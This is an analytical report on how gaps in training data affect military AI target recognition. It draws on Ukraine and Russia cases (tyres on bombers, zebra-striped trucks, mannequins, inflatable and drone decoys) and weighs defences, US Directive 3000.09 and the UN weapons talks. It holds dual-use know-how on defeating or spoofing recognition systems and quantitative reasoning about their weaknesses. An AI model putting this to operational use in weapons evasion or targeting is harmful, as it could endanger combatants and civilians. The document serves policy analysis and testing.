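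This was probably not a fair test of the tyres, because people seem to have done most of the target recognition. *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that operators flew the drones by video over Russian mobile phone networks. It says AI probably helped with targeting, but that nobody has publicly confirmed any autonomous strikes. The SSU said it combined AI with manual control. The AI function it described was for navigation, keeping a drone on its planned route after it lost its signal.

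The footage is also a one-sided sample, because the SSU had little reason to release video from a drone that flew past a bomber. The strike therefore can't show that tyres are useless against software. However, there seems to be no published case of a weapon missing an aircraft because of tyres.

### Training on museum aircraft

Soon after the strike, several outlets reported that Ukraine had trained recognition software on Soviet-built bombers in its own museums. If so, Ukraine filled a gap in its own system's training data. It could do this because it had inherited some of the same bomber types that Russia still flies. Its air museum at Poltava has a Tu-160, a Tu-22M3 and the country's last Tu-95MS.

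The reports rely on few sources. Litnarovych's *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases. Here’s How* relies on Clash Report, a military blogger. Euromaidan Press' *At least 150 AI-guided Ukrainian drones strike 41 Russian aircraft* quotes the same blogger, who wrote that Ukrainian military intelligence had scanned bombers the year before and trained AI to recognise them. GIPI's *Ukraine Trained AI for Its ‘Spiders Web’ Airfield Drone Attacks* adds a second source, the Ukrainian news site Antikor, which reported that military intelligence officers had taken hundreds of pictures at Poltava from every angle.

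GIPI also notes that Clash Report had mentioned the museum images the previous July, well before the strike. That makes the story more believable, since nobody could have invented it afterwards to explain a success. However, military intelligence reportedly took the pictures, while a separate service, the SSU, carried out the strike. The SSU's announcement does not mention museum aircraft. The two services may have shared the data, or the pictures may have had another purpose.

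CSIS writes that the museum aircraft "likely" served as training data. It notes that the SSU released pictures with points on the aircraft marked as targets, and that the later footage shows drones hitting those points. This is good evidence that somebody studied the aircraft carefully, but marked pictures would be just as useful for briefing human pilots as for training a network.

Even if the whole story is true, it does not show how well the software worked, because nobody has published its accuracy with or without the museum pictures. It also isn't clear that those pictures would have helped the software recognise bombers with tyres on their wings. Pictures of a museum bomber with bare wings would add missing angles but would not show the tyres, although Ukraine could have added tyres to the images after seeing them in satellite photographs.

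### Repainted ships and striped trucks

The Black Sea Fleet repainted some of its warships around the time Ukraine began to use Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile that compares its target with stored images. TWZ inferred that the new paint, which darkened large parts of the ships, was "very likely" intended to break up their outlines and prevent the missile from matching them to its stored images. TWZ described only the intended effect and gave no example of a missile failing to find a repainted ship.

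*Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026), another article on the same site, drops the earlier hedge and states the purpose of the ships' paint as a fact, without new evidence about the ships. The inference is reasonable given the timing, but the three articles that contain it repeat a single inference made by one outlet.

The trucks that prompted Newdick's article are closer to a deliberate use of a gap. Photographs of Russian army trucks with black-and-white stripes or swirls spread on social media in late May 2026, as Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on supply roads. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026).

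The evidence of purpose is a little better for the striped trucks than for the bombers or ships. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reposted France 24 article, reports that several pro-Russian bloggers said the aim was to confuse the guidance of drones, particularly those that use AI. These bloggers don't speak for the army, but they are on its side and may know people in it. The stripes also make a truck easier for people to notice, so they probably aren't meant to hide it from human eyes. That doesn't prove they are aimed at machines, because similar patterns on ships in the First World War were meant to mislead people by making a ship's course and speed hard to judge.

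People on both sides have doubted that the paint works. One of the Russian bloggers thought it unlikely to have any effect on modern algorithms. Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said it would not prevent strikes "in any way", in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). A commander would probably say this in public whether or not it was true, and the article gives no strike figures. Newdick considers the effect unknown.

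Part of the difficulty is that software and people both play a part in choosing targets. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, told Radio Free Europe that a human always authorises a strike. The Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses on supply roads, may pick out possible targets for an operator to confirm or change. If its software misses a striped truck, the operator may never get a prompt, but the stripes may draw the attention of an operator who is watching the video. The paint could therefore raise or lower the number of trucks lost. Finding out which would require comparing losses of striped and plain trucks on the same roads, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

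UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) reports that Humphreys expected any one pattern to have a "brief shelf life", although the classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of painted vehicles. Newdick suggests that the paint could backfire, since developers could train a drone to look for stripes that nothing else on the battlefield has. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher quoted by Modern Ghana, warns that a system trained too heavily on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle.

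### Dummy soldiers and launchers

On 8 November 2026 the Russian Telegram channel *Voenny Osvedomitel* posted pictures of fake air-defence positions on roadsides in occupied Ukraine, with broken-down cars, uniformed mannequins and machine guns pointing at the sky. The channel wrote that the positions were there to distract Ukrainian kamikaze drones. It did not mention AI, and many kamikaze drones have a human pilot, who could also mistake a mannequin for a soldier.

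The AI explanation came from Ukrainian commentators. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) quotes analysts at the Telegram channel Exilenova+, who called the mannequins "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones". DonPress' *Z-канал показал, как армия рф пытается обмануть украинские дроны* (2026) turns the Russian caption's claim into a similar theory, also qualified with "probably". The headline of УНН's *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ, щоб обдурити українські дрони* (2026) states without qualification that the mannequins were there to fool drones with AI.

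DonPress gives the inference some support, noting that Russian channels had been complaining about drones that aim themselves and resist jamming, so the Russians had a reason to try something against them. But it also offers two more ordinary explanations. The army may be short of men, or local commanders may be sending the pictures to their superiors as proof that somebody is guarding the roads. Mannequins had also drawn fire from human gunners earlier in the war. War on the Rocks recounts that Russian tank crews fired on Ukrainian mannequins near Kharkiv in the first weeks.

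The available evidence suggests that the dummy launcher was meant to fool drone operators rather than software. *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, published by Defense Express on 2 December 2026, reports that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found a mock-up of a Kozerog rocket launcher. According to the brigade, the Russians place such dummies near real weapons so that drone operators will find the dummy and stop looking. Its spokesman, Oleksii Falin, said the Russians also made a wrecked tank look like the one that had just fired, while the working tank stood in a better-hidden shelter nearby.

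The brigade saw through both, but successful dummies rarely make the news, because the people they fooled do not know it. Reports of discovered dummies therefore do not show how often dummies work. NATO's assessment after Kosovo had a similar problem, but with claimed hits that nobody could confirm.

Brüggmann (2026) reports in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* that Russia has imported about 110 million euros' worth of full-size inflatable dummies of aircraft, tanks, air-defence systems and guns, mostly from China. The goods were declared as military equipment, but the trade-data firm Import Genius noticed a customs code for plastic sheeting. Brüggmann writes that the newest models also imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and can deceive radar. According to the article, the dummies are meant to deceive Ukrainian reconnaissance drones. These drones may or may not use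 recognition software, either on board or in the systems that process their images.

In August 2024 David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said that advanced algorithms would let an adversary immediately dismiss an inflatable F-35 as a decoy, TWZ reported. But he was arguing for better decoys and gave no test results.

### Decoy drones over Ukraine and Iran

Decoys in the air are much better documented than dummies on the ground. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes how Russia has mixed unarmed drones into its attacks since 2024. The two main types, Gerbera and Parodiya, look enough like armed Shahed drones on radar that defenders treat them as threats. Maurin cites media reports that these decoys made up half of the drones launched. The headline of a Ukrainian report he links to gives a figure of about 40%, so the share probably varies over time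 or between counts.

The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Suppose an attack of 100 drones includes 50 decoys, and the defenders fire one $500,000 missile at each drone. They spend $25 million firing at decoys that cost Russia less than $500,000. Defenders who can't tell the decoys from the armed drones have little choice but to fire at both.

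A cheap interceptor makes defence much less expensive. Ukraine's Sting drone costs about $2,500, so 50 of them cost $125,000. This cost advantage shrinks or disappears if each decoy takes several Stings, or if the incoming drones fly where Stings cannot reach them. Ukraine now also makes its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defences.

American forces are using air-launched decoys against Iran. In *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying*, published in September, Newdick and Rogoway (2026) call recovered wreckage the clearest evidence of this so far. The ADM-160 is a small unmanned aircraft that appears on radar as a much larger one. Wreckage proves that a decoy came down, but not that Iran fired a missile at it. The article links the decoys to spying on Iran's air defences. A radar crew that reacts to a decoy may reveal its radar's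 location even without firing.

Both kinds of decoy are examples of spoofing and exhaustion, not of exploiting a gap. They succeed because they resemble something the defender already knows, whereas an object that exploits a gap succeeds because it is unlike the training examples. Russia only had to know that Ukrainian radars had tracked a great many Shaheds, not what was missing from Ukraine's data. Collecting more examples of Shaheds would not help the defenders, just as more examples of aircraft would not have helped a German radar operator faced with Window.

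Missing data can still matter when a new decoy first appears, because the system has no examples from which to learn how it differs from a real drone. Defenders can later collect wreckage and recordings to retrain the system, but this helps only if the sensor picks up some difference between the decoy and the drone. Otherwise, they need another sensor.

### What a soldier and decoy maker observed

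Édouard Maurin fought at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine and later founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in persuading armies that deception works. His article is unusually clear about which of its claims rest on observation.

On 5 January 2025, Maurin's unit did not know who held a trench that its men were due to occupy the next day. Knowing that the Russians were listening, he radioed for help and pretended to be inside it. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, coming out of a bunker to check the trench. This revealed that the Russians held the trench. The false call misled people, not software, by sounding like an ordinary call.

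Maurin draws on this and later episodes to argue that armies should try to deceive the whole automated chain that senses, classifies and decides, as well as the enemy commander. He calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result", and adds that not every targeting chain is automated. He expects an imitation to be most likely to work the first time the enemy encounters it, because a system trained on confirmed fakes will label the next one correctly. He also hypothesizes that even a rejected decoy might take up an analyst's time.

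Maurin would judge a decoy by whether the enemy spends more on it than it cost, and by whether it gives troops more freedom to move. A tired analyst or a cautious missile crew could produce either result without any error by recognition software, so passing both tests would be weak evidence of gaps in training data.

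## Defences, testing rules and the evidence for them

Retraining is the most direct defence against a gap, and its value depends largely on speed.

### Retraining

An opponent may only have to repaint some trucks to exploit a gap in the training data, but fixing the gap takes several steps. Someone has to notice that the system is making a mistake, collect and label images of whatever caused it, retrain the network, check that the new version hasn't become worse at something else, and install it.

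Suppose the opponent adopts a new appearance every $T$ days, never returns to an old one, and the defender needs $D$ days to catch up with each change. The gap is then open for this share of the time:

$$E = \min\left(1, \frac{D}{T}\right)$$

If targets change appearance every 90 days, a defender who needs 30 days to adapt is exposed a third of the time. A defender who needs 180 days is always exposed, even after cutting the delay to 90. An army with a slow process might therefore have to speed it up a great deal before seeing any benefit. Schuyler Moore of US Central Command warned about a delay of six months.

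The opponent also faces delays, since repainting a whole fleet takes time and some vehicles will keep their old look. But $D$ starts when the new appearance is first used, and noticing the change may be the slowest step, as it was in Iraq and Kosovo. Ukraine's use of battlefield data for training should at least speed up collection, although such footage mostly helps with vehicles that someone has spotted.

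The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data, but it doesn't specify how many days this may take. Developers must also test later changes, using automated tools whenever feasible, to make sure that critical safety features have not got worse.

This second requirement lengthens $D$, but it is justified because careless retraining can erase what a network has already learned, as it did in one of the drone-signal experiments.

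New training images can also reduce accuracy if they replace more useful ones. When Shaya replaced half of a radar network's 30° training images with 15° ones, the network's accuracy at 45° fell from 71.0% to 63.9%. An army that keeps its old images when it adds new ones may avoid this loss.

### Simulated images

Simulation could fill a gap in the training data before an opponent exploits it. Shaya suggests using computer models of vehicles to supply the angles missing from a radar library, but cautions that simulated images still differ from measured ones and that this difference would need its own tests.

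In the partial-library result, a network used the viewing angle as a clue to the vehicle. Simulated images could cause a similar problem. If an army simulated the steep views of only a few vehicles and measured those of the rest, a network might learn that a simulated look means one of those few. Real images of the same vehicles would lack that cue. This is untested, but simulating some steep views of every vehicle would be a sensible precaution.

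Rainey and colleagues found that simulated images can differ enough from measured ones for a classifier to flag many of the simulated images as outliers.

Simulated images are easy to produce once a good model of the vehicle exists, but building that model takes detailed knowledge, which an army is least likely to have about the enemy vehicles it most needs to simulate. Engineers can also simulate only what they think of, and few would have simulated a bomber with tyres on its wings before seeing a photograph of one.

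### A second sensor

An object that fools a camera may not fool a radar or a heat sensor. Suppose each of two sensors is fooled with probability $p$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, where 0 means that knowing one sensor's result tells you nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they always fail together. The chance that both are fooled is

$$P(\text{both}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

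The table shows what happens if each sensor is fooled 20% of the time.

| Correlation between errors | Both fooled | At least one fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 28% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

The 4% figure comes from multiplying 20% by 20%, which is correct only if the two sensors' errors are independent. If the errors always coincide, adding the second sensor doesn't lower the 20% error rate.

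The last column matters because adding a second sensor can make one kind of error more common. If a weapon attacks only when both sensors recognise a tank, a dummy has to fool both, but a real tank can escape by fooling just one. If the sensors' errors are independent, spoofing falls from 20% to 4% while evasion rises from 20% to 36%. If recognition by either sensor is enough, spoofing rises to 36% and evasion falls to 4%. The system could send every disagreement to an analyst, but in this example the sensors would disagree about 32% of objects.

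Gaps in training data are a likely cause of correlated errors. Suppose a fifth of objects are of types missing from both sensors' training data, and these fool each sensor 80% of the time, while other objects fool each sensor 5% of the time. Each sensor then has an overall error rate of 20%. Even if the two sensors err independently on any given type of object, both are fooled 13% of the time, more than three times the 4% found by multiplying their overall error rates. An opponent who uses only the missing types fools both sensors 64% of the time.

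Two camera systems trained on the same photographs probably share most of their gaps. A camera system and a radar system should share fewer, but a vehicle that an army has never observed is missing from both sets of training data. To measure the overlap, testers have to show the same objects to both systems and count how often both fail on the same one, because the overlap can't be calculated from separate accuracy scores.

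The German recovery from Window is evidence that other sensors can help, but it doesn't show exactly how much. A second sensor adds cost and weight and needs its own training data. These requirements are easier to meet in an expensive missile than in a cheap drone.

### Sending images to an analyst

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2022 article for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, Elie Alhajjar calls human involvement essential because people can recognise an attack on the software and correct it. That is plausible for a vehicle with a strange paint scheme, but Alhajjar gives no measurements. The system also has to select which images a person sees.

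A confidence threshold is the usual method, but it misses mistakes that the system makes with high confidence. Shaya proposes a rule for radar that doesn't rely on confidence. For each candidate vehicle, the system calculates the difference between the angle of the image and the nearest angle in the library for that vehicle. If the difference is large, it sends the image to an analyst. The system already has the information it needs for this, so the rule doesn't require a better network.

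Shaya did not test the rule. The partial-library figures suggest that a lot depends on what counts as a "candidate". In the hardest case, thirty vehicle types had training images at the test angle of 60°, and the other ten had them only at 15°.

Checking only the vehicle that the network has named would miss most of its errors on the missing types. The network labelled 89.5% of these types' images as one of the thirty, which all have library entries at 60°. The angle difference would therefore be zero, and the system would refer none of these errors. It would refer the remaining 10.5%, most of which the network had labelled correctly (9.0% of the total).

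The other extreme is to treat all forty vehicles as candidates. Ten of them have a 45° difference for every image taken at 60°, so the analyst would receive every image. At a minute each, 1,000 images would take nearly 17 hours.

A useful version would have to lie between these extremes. The system might check a shortlist based on the network's scores, or on what is known about the enemy vehicles nearby. This would catch an error only if the correct vehicle was on the shortlist, so the main thing to test is how often it is. The rule also can't help with a vehicle that has no library entry, or with one seen from a familiar angle in an unfamiliar scene.

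The analyst then has to do better than the software. People often failed to recognise Scud launchers in the Gulf War, but a Ukrainian brigade recognised that a rocket launcher was a dummy. The difference may be partly due to how long each group could look.

Supervisors may also find it hard to tell whether analysts are checking the labels. Suppose software labels 95% of objects correctly and an analyst must confirm each label. An analyst who approves every label without looking will be right 95% of the time, and a careful analyst will approve almost as many. A supervisor could tell them apart by adding images with known wrong labels to the queue, which would also show whether analysts become less careful as their workload grows.

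### When a civilian vehicle gets a target's name

A classifier trained only on military vehicles has to label a tractor as a military vehicle, unless an earlier stage removes it or an out-of-distribution detector rejects it. An analyst who sees only the label and a confidence score may have little reason to doubt the identification.

Even a system that rarely mistakes civilians for targets can be dangerous where civilians greatly outnumber targets. Suppose an area contains 1,000 civilian vehicles and 10 tanks, and the system recognises 90% of the tanks and mistakes 2% of the civilian vehicles for tanks. It will label 29 vehicles as tanks, and 20 of them will be civilian.

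Now suppose the opponent starts disguising tanks, and the army responds by loosening the threshold so that the system recognises 98% of them. If this raises the error rate on civilian vehicles to 5%, the army finds on average less than one extra tank and mislabels 30 more civilian vehicles. These numbers are invented, but loosening a threshold always risks mislabelling more civilian vehicles. A disguise can therefore endanger civilians even if the system still recognises the disguised tank.

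In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) argued that adversaries have a reason to manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths, because the United States could then lose access to bases in other countries. He cites no case in which this has happened, but asks whether the Pentagon has assessed the risk.

This would be a form of spoofing in which the system mistakes a real civilian or friendly vehicle for a target.

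### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense directive uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. It treats spoofing, decoys, unanticipated battlefield situations, software errors and human mistakes as possible causes of failure. The aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives, but the directive gives no numerical limit. It explicitly rejects minimising risk by never engaging targets.

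The 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It is weaker in one respect than the 2012 version, which stated that the department's testing and training measures would "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. The 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. Paul Scharre, director of studies at the American think tank CNAS, called this a softer requirement (CNAS, 2023).

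The newer wording is probably more realistic, because no test can ensure good performance against every object an opponent might build. The mention of practicable countermeasures also sensibly shifts attention away from inputs that exist only in theory. But somebody has to judge what is practicable, and the testers may overlook the same possibilities the developers did.

The testing rules apply to autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action, and to semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets an operator has selected. They do not cover unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons, so software that only recommends targets to an analyst seems to fall outside the directive, even though its mistakes can also lead to a strike. In the letter, Gallego asks about friendly fire resulting from such recommendations.

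Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, before formal development and again before fielding. The officials must verify that somebody is monitoring for changes in the operating environment and the incoming data that could cause failures. A modified weapon needs a new review if the expected countermeasures differ substantially from those considered in the earlier one. The new review is a reasonable safeguard against an opponent who adapts, but it could also delay the response. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

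Semi-autonomous weapons and some operator-supervised defensive systems don't need this approval, so the boundary between the categories is important. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The directive does not guarantee human review of each target either. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that this wording does not mean a human is in the loop. A commander can exercise that judgment when deciding to use the weapon, which may then operate autonomously.

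These rules may change, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". Gallego worried that a hurried rewrite would compress testing. Both could be right, since the effect on safeguards depends on the details of the new version.

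Testing also needs staff and money. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request proposed cutting its operational testing office's budget by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The office sets standards for realistic testing and evaluates whether the weapons it oversees meet them.

By contrast, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June that would write the directive's review process into law and specify testing criteria. The bill would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the armed services reported honestly, the repository could supply some of the evidence missing from Ukraine, though the public might not see it. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would get through Congress.

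### The Red Cross position and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A strict reading of "sufficiently" might rule out any autonomous weapon that relies on a large neural network, because nobody can predict how such a network will label every unfamiliar object. A looser reading would take into account where and how long the weapon operates. A weapon searching a small patch of open sea will encounter fewer unfamiliar objects than one searching a town, so limits on area and time can make a weapon more predictable without retraining its software.

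The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate, have held discussions since 2014. Under the latest mandate, agreed in 2023, a group of government experts was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025).

Because decisions need consensus, a single state can delay or block them. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* recounts that Russia blocked the rules of procedure at the meeting that agreed the mandate, holding up proceedings for more than a day. The campaign group, which wants a treaty, was disappointed that the mandate ran until 2026 without providing for negotiations. The UN secretary-general and the Red Cross had called for a legal instrument by that year.

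Predictability was one of the disputed subjects. Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows disarmament talks, reported in its *CCW Report* that some participants complained before the March 2026 session that the draft had lost previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems altogether. In March, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that 128 states would discuss a non-binding text.

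The experts' chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The adoption did not create a treaty or a testing requirement. According to a United Nations transcript of the experts' September session, Turkey's representative called the elements "a solid basis" for work under a future mandate.

Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, including 66 parties to the convention, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. The convention's review conference was to decide on a new mandate. Reaching Critical Will's *Seventh CCW Review Conference* listed the conference for 16–20 November 2026 in Geneva.
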